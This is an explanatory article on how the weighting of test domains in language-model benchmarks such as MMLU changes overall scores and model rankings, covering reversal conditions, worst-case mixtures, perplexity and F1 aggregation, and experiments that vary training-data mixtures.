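# Testing language models under different mixtures of test domains

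## Test mixtures and weighted scores

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer new text. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks cover several domains, such as mathematics, code and law, and their publishers combine the results into one score. That score depends on how well a model does in each domain and how much each domain counts. Changing the weights of the domains can change a model's score, and sometimes which of two models ranks higher, even if all the answers stay the same.

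### From answers to one number

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, describe the usual evaluation procedure. Evaluators collect a model's response to every question, score each response, aggregate the scores (usually by averaging), and then compare models by the result. A plain average gives every question the same weight, which makes sense if the questions are a representative sample of those users will ask. Ailem and colleagues argue that they generally aren't, because different users need the model for different things.

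Some definitions make the decision visible. A question is one test item, scored on its own. A domain is a named group of questions, and a model's domain score is its average over the questions in that group, for instance the percentage it answers correctly. A test mixture is a set of weights, one per domain, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. With K domains, weights $w_k$ and domain scores $s_k$, the mixture-weighted score is

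$$S(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k$$

When the metric is accuracy, $S(w)$ is the percentage chance that the model correctly answers a randomly drawn question. The draw first picks a domain with the probabilities in $w$, then picks a question at random from that domain.

Two choices of $w$ are standard. The question-weighted average, which many papers call the micro average, sets each weight to the domain's share of the questions, so large domains dominate. The equal-domain average, or macro average, sets every weight to 1/K. An evaluator with a particular use in mind can instead choose weights that match it, called the target mixture. Every average uses weights, and an "overall score" reported without them is usually the question-weighted average.

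In an invented example, two models take a test with 600 questions in maths, 200 in code and 200 in law. Model A scores 82 in maths, 64 in code and 70 in law. Model B scores 74, 68 and 71.

| Test mixture | Maths | Code | Law | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-weighted | 60% | 20% | 20% | 76.0 | 72.2 | +3.8 |
| Equal domains | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 72.0 | 71.0 | +1.0 |
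| Mostly code and law | 20% | 40% | 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | −0.4 |

Both models give the same answers in all three rows. A gap is one model's score minus another's, and A's gaps over B are +8 in maths, −4 in code and −1 in law. At any mixture the overall gap is therefore 8 times the weight of maths, minus 4 times the weight of code, minus the weight of law. Most of A's comfortable lead in the top row comes from the 600 maths questions. With equal domains the two models are in a near tie, which here means that their overall scores differ by one percentage point or less. In the bottom row B is ahead. Such a change of order is a reversal, and it can happen only because B beats A in at least one domain. (Whether a gap of 0.4 points means anything on a test of this size is a separate matter, since another set of questions might have given a different result.)

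Real pairs of models often have similar overall scores but different subject profiles. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines pairs with similar overall scores on the English questions in *BenchHub*, a collection of benchmarks labeled by subject and skill. It reports a median gap of 1.24 points in overall score, while the median difference between the models' subject profiles was 4.70 points.

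### The uneven subjects of MMLU

The best-known real case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for professional exams. The designers required at least 100 test questions per subject but didn't require the same number for each, and they computed accuracy across all the questions.

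The subjects vary widely in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of test questions in each, 14,042 in total, though the original paper gives a total of 14,079. Professional law has 1,534 questions and moral scenarios has 895, while ten subjects, including abstract algebra, college chemistry and medical genetics, have 100 each.

| Subject | Questions | Weight, question-weighted | Weight, equal domains |
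|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

In the question-weighted average, professional law alone outweighs the ten smallest subjects together, which hold 7.1% of the questions. Few, if any, uses of a language model seem to call for those proportions. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's strongest model, had especially low accuracy in the two largest subjects, professional law and moral scenarios. Those two subjects make up 17.3% of the score under question weighting and 3.5% under equal weighting, so GPT-3's low accuracy in them lowers the question-weighted score more.

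Meta has published both equal-domain and question-weighted averages for the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, before their fine-tuning as chat assistants. The model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives the equal-domain averages, and *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* adds the question-weighted ones. On MMLU, the smallest model scores 66.7 with equal domains and 65.6 with equal questions, while the largest scores slightly lower with equal domains, at 85.2, than with equal questions, at 85.4. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the largest model scores 61.6 with equal domains and 59.6 with equal questions. Shifts of this size cannot change the order of models nearly 20 points apart, as the smallest and largest are on MMLU, but they are larger than many of the gaps between close competitors.

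One reason for such modest shifts is that subject scores tend to rise and fall together. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 4,272 models on 56 of the MMLU subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between the scores in two subjects, with a low of 0.489. But the models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and across so wide a range, a general difference between weak and strong models can produce high correlations by itself. The correlations therefore don't show how two models of similar strength differ. Xie and colleagues conclude that raw totals are an unfair summary because the subjects are unequal in size.

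A test mixture can also give a domain no weight at all. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain why two leaderboards in Stanford's HELM project often show different MMLU scores for the same model. One covers all 57 subjects. The other, HELM Lite, covers five: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Those five contain 514 of the 14,042 questions. The other 52 subjects, including law, have zero weight in HELM Lite, and a reader can't tell this from the label "MMLU" alone.

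### Equal weights depend on the grouping

Equal-domain averaging removes the influence of domain size, but the result then depends on how the evaluator divides the test into domains. Suppose the evaluator of models A and B groups code and law together as "other", then averages first within each group and then across the two groups. Maths has a weight of one half, code and law have a quarter each, and A leads by 2.75 points. If the evaluator instead groups maths with code as "technical", law has a weight of one half and A's lead shrinks to 0.5 points, although both methods weight the two groups equally and use the same answers.

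Averaging in two stages is common. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, averages the benchmarks within each category and then averages the categories, so that a category with many benchmarks cannot dominate the score. Each benchmark's weight is then 1 divided by the product of the number of categories and the number of benchmarks in its category. Adding a benchmark to a category lowers the weight of the others in that category but does not change the weights in other categories.

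*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception for models that take images as well as text, reports a question-weighted average, an average over 7 broad categories and another over 21 narrower abilities. The ability groups range from 10 to 484 questions. One more correct answer adds 10 points to the smallest group's score and about 0.21 points to the largest group's, so in the average over abilities, a question from the smallest group counts almost fifty times as much as one from the largest. Weighting domains equally therefore means that a few questions may determine a large part of the score.

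### What reweighting leaves out

In the formula for $S(w)$, the weights vary and the domain scores stay fixed, so the formula covers only one of the ways a test can differ from the model's intended use.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a notation that keeps the cases apart. They study classifiers whose training data differ from the data they meet later, and they write each body of data as a mixture of groups:

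$$P_{\text{src}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{tar}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, which in this case is a test domain, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the domain's shares before and after the change. If only the shares differ, an evaluator who knows a model's score in every domain can reweight those scores to get its score on the new mixture, without running the model again. The result is exact apart from the uncertainty in the domain scores.

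A change within a domain alters $P_g$. If the maths questions on the test are school exercises but users bring university problems, Model A's 82 in maths doesn't describe what those users will get, and no set of weights on 82, 64 and 70 can correct that. Changing how the questions are put to the model also changes the domain scores without changing the weights. Mai and Liang cite Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 83.7 on MMLU with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples and 90.04 with a more elaborate method.

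Which of these two cases applies depends on how fine the labels are. MMLU has separate subjects for elementary, high school and college mathematics, so a move from school exercises to university problems is partly a change in shares, which reweighting can account for. If all three subjects were labelled "maths", reweighting could not account for the move. However, finer labels leave fewer questions in each domain, which makes each domain's score less certain.

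If a fifth of users' questions concern medicine and the test has no medical questions, the weighted score can't be calculated exactly, but it can be bounded. Model A scores 72.0 with equal weights on its three domains. If those domains keep their equal proportions but shrink to 80% of the total, they contribute 57.6 points, and medicine adds between 0 and 20. Model A's score is therefore between 57.6 and 77.6, a range too wide to help anyone choose between A and B. Yang and colleagues treat the corresponding problem in training, where a kind of example is missing from the training data and appears later, as a separate and harder type of shift.

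### Measures that do not average

The formula also assumes that the score on a mixture is the weighted sum of the domain scores. This holds for any measure that averages scores computed separately for each item. Accuracy is one such measure, because each answer is right or wrong regardless of the others. Another is log loss, which researchers use to test how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Log loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The natural weights for log loss are the domains' shares of tokens, so a domain with a few long documents can outweigh one with many short ones.

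Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so a model's perplexity on a mixture is the weighted geometric mean of its perplexities on the domains: each domain's perplexity is raised to the power of its weight, and the results are multiplied together. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 in one domain and 80 in another, and each supplies half the tokens. The log losses are about 3.00 and 4.38, and their average is 3.69, so the perplexity on the mixture is 40. The ordinary average of 20 and 80 is 50.

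Averaging perplexities directly can change which model appears better. A second model with perplexities of 30 and 60 has an ordinary average of 45, which looks better than the first model's 50 because lower is better. But its perplexity on the combined text is 42.4, which is worse than the first model's 40. An evaluator can avoid this error by averaging the log losses and then taking the exponential.

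Averaging perplexities directly can produce a very large error when one value is extreme. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, measured perplexity in 546 domains of English text and code. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of academic text from another. With equal token weights, the combined perplexity would be about 2,300, while the ordinary average is above 195,000 and depends almost entirely on the first collection. Magnusson and colleagues warn that domains can differ because of how the text was processed as well as how it was written. They recommend measuring many domains separately rather than relying on any single prescribed mix.

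F1 fails for another reason. Researchers use it when a model has to find rare items, such as contracts that contain a certain clause. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) defines it from three counts: the items the model flags correctly (tp), those it flags wrongly (fp) and those it misses (fn).

$$F1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}$$

Accuracy is linear in its counts and F1 is not, so F1 on pooled documents can differ from the average of the F1 scores for equally sized domains. For example, a model might be tested on two domains with 1,000 documents each. In the first, it flags 90 documents correctly, flags 10 wrongly and misses 10, for an F1 of 0.90. In the second, it flags 10 correctly, flags 40 wrongly and misses 40, for an F1 of 0.20. Accuracy is 98% in the first domain, 92% in the second and 95% on the pooled documents, which is the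 average of the two. Pooled F1 is 0.67, while the average of the two F1 scores is 0.55.

Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the domains' F1 scores, with each domain weighted by the number of documents that truly have the clause plus the number that the model flags. In the example, the second domain gets one third of the weight. If the model flagged 100 documents there instead of 50, that weight would rise to 43%. Two models tested on the same documents can therefore be scored with different domain weights, which nobody chose. Computing F1 in each domain and then averaging with stated weights keeps the mixture the same for both models, but the result is no longer the F1 of any actual set of documents.

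## What the mathematics says about changing the weights

For accuracy and other scores that average over questions, the effect of reweighting is easy to work out. If $g_k$ is model A's score minus model B's in domain $k$, subtracting B's mixture-weighted score from A's gives the overall gap:

$$G(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k g_k$$

This gap is linear in the weights, so moving one percentage point of weight from one given domain to another changes it by the same amount whatever the starting mixture. In the invented example, A's gaps were +8 in maths, −4 in code and −1 in law, so each percentage point of weight moved from maths to code reduces A's lead by 0.12 points.

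### When the order can reverse

If A scores at least as high as B in every domain, none of the $g_k$ is negative. A weighted average cannot fall below its lowest term, so B cannot lead under any mixture. If B leads in one domain, it also leads under the mixture that puts all its weight on that domain. So when A leads under the original mixture, the ranking can reverse exactly when B leads in some domain, that is, when the domain gaps differ in sign.

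Economists use the same argument to check national rankings. The Human Development Index originally averaged a country's scores for health, education and income with equal weights. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) compares two leads of about 0.006 on this index: Australia's over Sweden and Ireland's over Canada. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so no weights can put Sweden first. Ireland scored higher than Canada on only two, and moving 0.05 of weight from each of the other components to health puts Canada ahead. Across 177 countries, 69.8% of pairs have an order that no weights can reverse. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, whose scores are close together, this is true of only 4 of the 45 pairs. Changing the weights could probably also reverse the order of most close competitors on a model leaderboard.

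In their revised paper, *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) point out that a lead in every component survives any rescaling that keeps the order within each component. An evaluator can therefore check whether one model leads in every domain even when the domains have no common unit, for instance when code is scored by pass rate and writing by a rating out of five.

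The number of pairs with a fixed order depends on how closely the domains agree. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, describe this relationship using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With two domains and no ties, no mixture can reverse a pair exactly when both domains put it in the same order, so the share of pairs with a fixed order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.5 between maths and code would leave a quarter of all pairs open to reversal.

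### The smallest shift that erases a lead

If an evaluator moves an amount of weight $\delta$ from domain $i$ to domain $j$, the gap falls by $\delta(g_i - g_j)$. The fall per unit of weight is greatest when the weight moves from the domain with the largest gap to the one with the smallest. The smallest amount that brings A's lead to zero is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{G(w)}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}}$$

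provided that the domain with the largest gap has that much weight to give. With equal domains, A leads by 1 point and its domain gaps range from +8 to −4, so $\delta^*$ is 1/12. Moving about 8 points of weight from maths to code produces an exact tie, and moving any more puts B ahead. At the question-weighted mixture the lead is 3.8 points and $\delta^*$ is about 32 points, which maths, at 60%, can supply.

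The proviso matters when A's lead comes from more than one domain. Suppose A led in law by 3 points instead of trailing by 1, and the weights were 80% for law and 10% each for maths and code. A's overall lead would be 2.8 points, and the formula would require moving 23 points of weight from maths to code, but maths has only 10. Moving those 10 lowers the lead to 1.6. Eliminating the rest means moving another 23 points of weight from law to code, because A's lead is 7 points higher in law than in code. The total moved is about 33 points of weight.

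The formula also shows why the size of a lead is a poor guide to its stability. A one-point lead disappears after a shift of 8 percentage points of weight when the domain gaps range from +8 to −4, but only after a shift of 33 when they range from +2 to −1.

Foster and colleagues instead measure the distance by blending the original mixture with an arbitrary one and asking how large the arbitrary part can be before the order might reverse. The worst case for A puts all the arbitrary weight on the domain where A trails B most, so the limit is A's overall lead divided by the sum of that lead and B's largest domain lead. With equally weighted domains, the limit for A and B is 1/(1+4), or 20%. The blend takes weight from law as well as maths, so code's weight rises by 13 percentage points before the models tie, compared with 8 for the most direct transfer.

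Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new mixture $v$ it is $\sum_k v_k \log(v_k/w_k)$, which is zero when $v$ equals $w$ and grows as they separate. The s-value is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest divergence that brings the average to zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and a value of 0 means that no shift will do it. To find it, an evaluator needs to search over only one number, $\lambda$:

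$$s = \inf_{\lambda} \sum_k w_k e^{\lambda g_k}$$

With equal domains, A's lead has an s-value of 0.98, and the nearest tied mixture is about 24% maths, 40% code and 35% law. At the question-weighted mixture, the s-value is 0.78. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating any s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability. By that rule, even the 3.8-point lead is unstable, although maths has to fall from 60% to 26% of the test to erase it. They add that the threshold should depend on the expected shifts. For a test with a few named domains, reporting the tied mixture is probably more useful, since a reader can judge whether 26% maths is plausible.

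All these calculations keep the questions within each domain in fixed proportions. Without that restriction, almost any lead is fragile. A single question's gap is 1 if only A answers it correctly, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. By the formula for $\delta^*$, moving half a percentage point of weight from questions only A gets right to questions only B gets right erases a one-point lead. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the same point about statistical estimates in general and recommends limiting the kinds of shift considered.

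### The spread under random weights

The smallest shift is measured in the most damaging direction. An evaluator with no particular direction in mind can draw weights at random and see how much the gap varies. The weights usually come from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that add up to 1 and treats every domain alike. When its one parameter, $\alpha$, is 1, all mixtures are equally likely, and larger values keep the draws closer to equal weights. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), a study of how much independent information benchmarks provide, tests a public leaderboard this way with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10.

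Simulation isn't necessary to find the spread for a single pair of models. Under this distribution the weights have the variances and covariances

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_k) = \frac{K-1}{K^2(K\alpha+1)}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(w_j, w_k) = \frac{-1}{K^2(K\alpha+1)}$$

The covariance is negative because a gain for one domain has to come from the others. Substituting both into the variance of $\sum_k w_k g_k$ gives

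$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \frac{K\sum_k g_k^2 - \left(\sum_k g_k\right)^2}{K^2(K\alpha+1)} = \frac{V_g}{K\alpha+1}$$

where $V_g$ is the variance of the domain gaps around their mean, dividing by $K$. The mean of $G$ is the gap at equal weights.

A leads B by a mean of 1 point, and the three domain gaps differ from that mean by 7, −5 and −2, so their variance is (49 + 25 + 4)/3 = 26. At $\alpha = 1$, the overall gap has a variance of 26/4 and a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, more than twice A's mean lead. B is ahead in 11/27 of all mixtures, or 41%. At $\alpha = 10$, the variance is 26/31, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points, and B is ahead in roughly 14% of draws. The weight on maths in those draws has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so $\alpha = 10$ still allows substantial changes in the mixture.

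The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the number of domains in the test. With the 57 subjects of MMLU, $\alpha = 1$ divides the variance of the gaps by 58, compared with 4 for three domains, because random weights on many small domains largely average out. A study that finds stable rankings under random weights on 57 subjects has therefore tested much milder changes than one that uses three domains. Real changes in use are often less random. For example, a law firm adopting a model would raise the weight of several legal subjects together.

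An evaluator can also centre the draws on a chosen mixture $m$ by giving domain $k$ the parameter $c\,m_k$, where $c$ is positive and larger values keep the draws closer to $m$. The variance of $G$ is then the $m$-weighted variance of the domain gaps divided by $c+1$. Around the question-weighted mixture with $c = 30$, the standard deviation is again about 0.9 points, but A's lead is 3.8 points, so reversals are rare. These standard deviations reflect only variation in the weights, and leave out question sampling error and run-to-run variation.

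### Worst-case mixtures

Some evaluators want to know how badly a model could do if its users' mixture of domains differs from the test's. If any mixture is allowed, the lowest possible average is the model's score in its weakest domain, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it. Models A and B both do worst in code, where they score 64 and 68.

A model can have a better worst case than another and still score lower on some mixtures. Suppose one model scores 80 in maths and 60 in code, and a second scores 59 in maths and 79 in code. The first has the better worst case, 60 against 59, but it loses by 19 points on code alone. The first model's worst case is a mixture of only code and the second's is a mixture of only maths, so comparing the two minimums does not show which model is better for any single group of users.

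The unrestricted worst case also ignores how common each domain is. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, who train models against the worst case, limit the weight of each topic to its original share divided by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$v_k \le \frac{w_k}{\alpha}$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.) Any mixture within the cap could come from a subset containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the original test. To find the worst mixture, an evaluator sorts the domains from highest loss to lowest and gives each as much weight as its cap allows until the weights add up to 1. No other mixture can be worse, since moving any weight would shift it to a domain with an equal or lower loss.

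An example in Oren and colleagues' paper has three topics with losses of 40, 30 and 60 and an $\alpha$ of 0.2. The paper prints their shares as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1, so this report uses 0.7 for the second share. The change doesn't affect the worst mixture. The caps on the topics' weights are 1.0, 3.5 and 0.5. In the worst mixture, the third topic gets its full 0.5 because it has the highest loss, the first gets the remaining 0.5, and the second gets nothing. This raises the average loss from 35 to 50. On a test of 100 questions, it corresponds to choosing 20 from the topics with the highest losses, with all 10 from the third topic and 10 from the first.

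| $\alpha$ | Weight on topic 1 (loss 40) | Weight on topic 2 (loss 30) | Weight on topic 3 (loss 60) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

For models A and B, starting from the question-weighted mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$, the procedure gives 40% code, 40% law and 20% maths for both models. This is the "mostly code and law" mixture from the first example, where B leads by 0.4 points. A's lead of 3.8 points can therefore be reversed even if no domain's share is allowed to more than double.

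Raw loss is also a problem when some domains are harder than others for any model. Long news stories are less predictable than restaurant reviews, so a good model can have a higher log loss on news while doing relatively worse on reviews. Oren and colleagues subtract an estimate of the best achievable loss in each topic, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. If those baselines were 30, 25 and 55 in the example above, the excess losses would be 10, 5 and 5. The worst mixture would then put all its weight on the first topic, even though the third has the highest raw loss.

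### Worst cases when nobody has named the groups

A capped mixture can reveal only weaknesses that match the domain labels. It could miss, for example, that a model handles law well on average but fails on long legal questions with several parties. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a way to test for such weaknesses without listing the groups in advance. The evaluator chooses attributes $Z$ of each test item, such as prompt length, and a minimum subpopulation size $\alpha$. The method then estimates the average loss in the worst subpopulation of at least that size, where membership depends only on $Z$.

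If $\mu(z)$ is the expected loss for items with attributes $z$, the worst-case loss is

$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

The best choice of $\eta$ is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of items from the rest, and $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu$ over that fraction. Financial analysts use the same quantity to measure rare large losses and call it conditional value at risk. When $Z$ is just the domain label, $W_\alpha$ is the capped worst case. In the example with three topics, the cutoff is 40, and the formula gives 40 + (0.1 × 20)/0.2 = 50.

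In practice, an evaluator sees one loss per item and never observes $\mu$. Picking the items with the highest losses would mostly select items whose losses were high by chance. Li and colleagues therefore split the data. They train a predictor of loss from $Z$ on one part, then average its predictions over the worst fraction of the other part. Errors in the predictor would bias this average, so they add a correction based on the differences between actual and predicted losses in the selected group. They then swap the parts and average the results. Under their assumptions, the estimate has a valid confidence interval even if the predictor's error shrinks slowly as data is added. Given a maximum acceptable loss, the same approach can find the smallest group size at which the model still meets it.

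In their main test, Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of satellite images that all scored about 60% on pictures taken up to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another, built on a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst-case measure. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, the classifier with the best worst case scored 56% and the one with the lowest average loss scored 51%. On pictures from Africa, where all the classifiers did worst, these two scored 38% and 31%. So the classifier with the better worst case on old data also did better on later data, although this is one comparison of four models. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, linear regression did as well on the worst-case measure as three alternatives, and all four models had losses up to six times their average in groups of 5% of patients.

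Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator hold some variables fixed while others shift. For a language model, this could mean keeping the domain shares constant and changing the mix of short and long prompts within each domain. Their own case is a model that diagnoses sepsis. They kept patients' demographics and disease rates fixed and varied which patients received a laboratory test. At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients; at a second hospital, the figure was 23%. The worst 39% subsample from the first hospital also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's estimated accuracy there roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write the size of the subsample as $1-\alpha$, so their $\alpha$ runs the opposite way to Li and colleagues'.)

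In this method, Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cutoff as a separate quantity and give a proof that their estimator corrects for bias. Li and colleagues argue that the proof is wrong. The two teams define the worst case in much the same way but disagree about the estimate and its confidence interval. Small groups of test items are difficult for both methods because the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the group's size. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that a predictor which smooths over rare, high-loss items can make the worst case look better than it is.

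### Worst cases that would never happen

The search for the worst group can find one that no real population resembles. Oren and colleagues object to worst cases over arbitrary sentences because the search picks out ungrammatical and unusual sentences, and no application would consist of those. They use topics instead, to restrict the search to plausible changes.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use a simulation to raise the objection against Subbaswamy and colleagues' method too. Half the simulated patients are sick, and doctors test about 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The worst subsample of any size below 27% contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. This corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Holding the disease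 rate fixed did not prevent this, because the method could still choose any mix of tested and untested patients within each group.

Thams and colleagues propose describing the change directly, for example as a shift in the odds that a doctor orders a test, and putting a limit on its size. They acknowledge that if the limits leave out changes that occur in practice, the worst case will be too optimistic.

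A simple version for domain mixtures sets a range for each weight. If an evaluator believes that every domain's true weight lies within 5 percentage points of one third, the worst mixture for A moves 5 points of weight from maths to code and leaves A ahead by 0.4. If the weights could differ by 10 points, the same move would put B ahead by 0.2. How pessimistic the worst case is therefore depends on the allowed range, and the evaluator needs a reason for that range from outside the test scores.

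### How well one composite can track two benchmarks

Reweighting also has a limit when many models are compared at once. A composite score may have to stand in for two benchmarks that rank models differently, and Sha and Zhao prove a ceiling on how well it can do so. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two benchmark scores, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models, with correlation $\rho$ greater than −1. For a composite $c = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$ with positive weights,

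$$\max_{w_1, w_2 > 0}\ \min\big(\operatorname{corr}(c,s_1),\ \operatorname{corr}(c,s_2)\big) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

A short proof starts from the two correlations:

$$\operatorname{corr}(c,s_1) = \frac{w_1 + \rho w_2}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(c,s_2) = \frac{w_2 + \rho w_1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1 w_2$$

The smaller of the two correlations cannot exceed their average, $(1+\rho)(w_1+w_2)/(2\sqrt{D})$. Since $D = (w_1+w_2)^2 - 2(1-\rho)w_1w_2$, and $w_1w_2$ is at most $(w_1+w_2)^2/4$, $D$ is at least $(w_1+w_2)^2(1+\rho)/2$. Substituting this lower bound into the average gives the ceiling. With equal weights, the two correlations are the same and $D$ equals its lower bound, so the composite reaches the ceiling.

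If two benchmarks correlate at 0.96, the ceiling on how closely one composite score can track both is 0.99, so combining them loses almost nothing. The ceiling is 0.87 when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.71 when the benchmarks are unrelated. It drops to 0.42 at a correlation of −0.64, which Sha and Zhao found between two benchmarks in a selected group of 188 models. The 0.42 is approximate because the theorem concerns ordinary (Pearson) correlations and Sha and Zhao applied it to rank correlations. The ceiling applies only to tracking both benchmarks together. A composite can track one of them as closely as anyone likes if it gives that one nearly all the weight.

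The equal weights in the theorem apply to the rescaled scores. Suppose two unrelated benchmarks have standard deviations of 10 and 5 points across the models. Averaging their percentages equally gives the first twice the weight of the second after rescaling, and the composite correlates at 0.89 with the first and 0.45 with the second. Doubling the weight on the second benchmark's percentages brings both correlations to 0.71. The highest correlation a composite can have with every benchmark at once falls as benchmarks are added. For $K$ unrelated benchmarks it is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.41 for six.

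## Experiments that train models and vary the domain mixture

Reweighting a finished test can show that one model leads on maths-heavy mixtures and another on legal ones. It can't show how the first model became better at maths. Researchers who train the models themselves can look for the cause, because they can change the domains in the training data and keep everything else the same. If $p$ is the training mixture, meaning each domain's share of the training data, then every domain score depends on $p$, and the score at test mixture $w$ is

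$$S(w, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k(p)$$

The calculations so far changed $w$ and kept the models fixed. Training experiments change $p$ and often use only one $w$. If two training runs differ only in $p$, any difference in their scores comes from $p$ or from run-to-run variation.

### Restaurant reviews mixed with news

Oren and colleagues, who introduced the capped worst case for topics, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2019. They trained models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp, a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and added increasing amounts of news text. They tested each model on a separate set of Yelp sentences. The model trained on Yelp alone had a perplexity of 32. Adding 4.5 million news sentences, which reduced Yelp to 10% of the training data, raised perplexity to 43, even though the Yelp training sentences were the same.

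With some news mixed in and Yelp at 70% of the data, the model predicted reviews slightly better than with Yelp alone. Predictions became much worse only once Yelp fell below 40%. Oren and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which minimizes the average loss over all sentences and so fits the common news sentences at the expense of the rare reviews. Part of the decline could also come from training on fewer reviews. The paper gives a single training length of 30,000 batches with 500 sentences each. If every run had that length, the model trained on 10% Yelp saw a tenth as many reviews, counting repeats, as the model trained only on Yelp.

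Their remedy, topic CVaR (for conditional value at risk), trains the model on the worst mixture that the cap allows:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the training sentences into 10 topics by their vocabulary, without knowing which sentences came from Yelp.
2. During training, the program keeps a running average of the model's excess loss over the baseline in each topic.
3. From these averages, it finds the worst mixture within the cap.
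4. It multiplies each sentence's effect on the model by its topic's new weight divided by the topic's original share. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the multiplier is 5 for the worst topics. For topics outside the worst set it would be 0, but Oren and colleagues use a minimum of 0.1 to keep training stable.

With Yelp at 10% of the data, this method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points compared with standard training, about half of the 11-point increase. A version that used the true labels (Yelp or news) instead of the 10 topics did only slightly better. The method also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

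They then removed one part of the method at a time. Without topics, perplexity was above 80 at every training mixture because the model concentrated on garbled sentences. Without the baseline, it concentrated on news, and its advantage on Yelp shrank.

Oren and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) or error bars. An increase from 32 to 43 is probably too large to be chance. Some of their other comparisons, such as how much worse the results are with the wrong $\alpha$, show differences of only 2 or 3 points, which are harder to judge from single runs.

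This design varies the training mixture but tests only on Yelp, so it measures how training data affect the score on one domain, not how a ranking of models responds to other test weights. In the paper's sentence-by-sentence comparison, the model trained with topic CVaR predicts Yelp sentences better, while the model with standard training predicts common news sentences better, so a test with enough news would probably reverse their ranking.

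### Using the worst case to choose training data

Later work used the same idea to choose the training mixture before the main training run. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second small model, shifting weight during training towards the domains where that model is furthest behind the reference. It discards the second model and uses the average of these domain weights as the training mixture for a much larger model.

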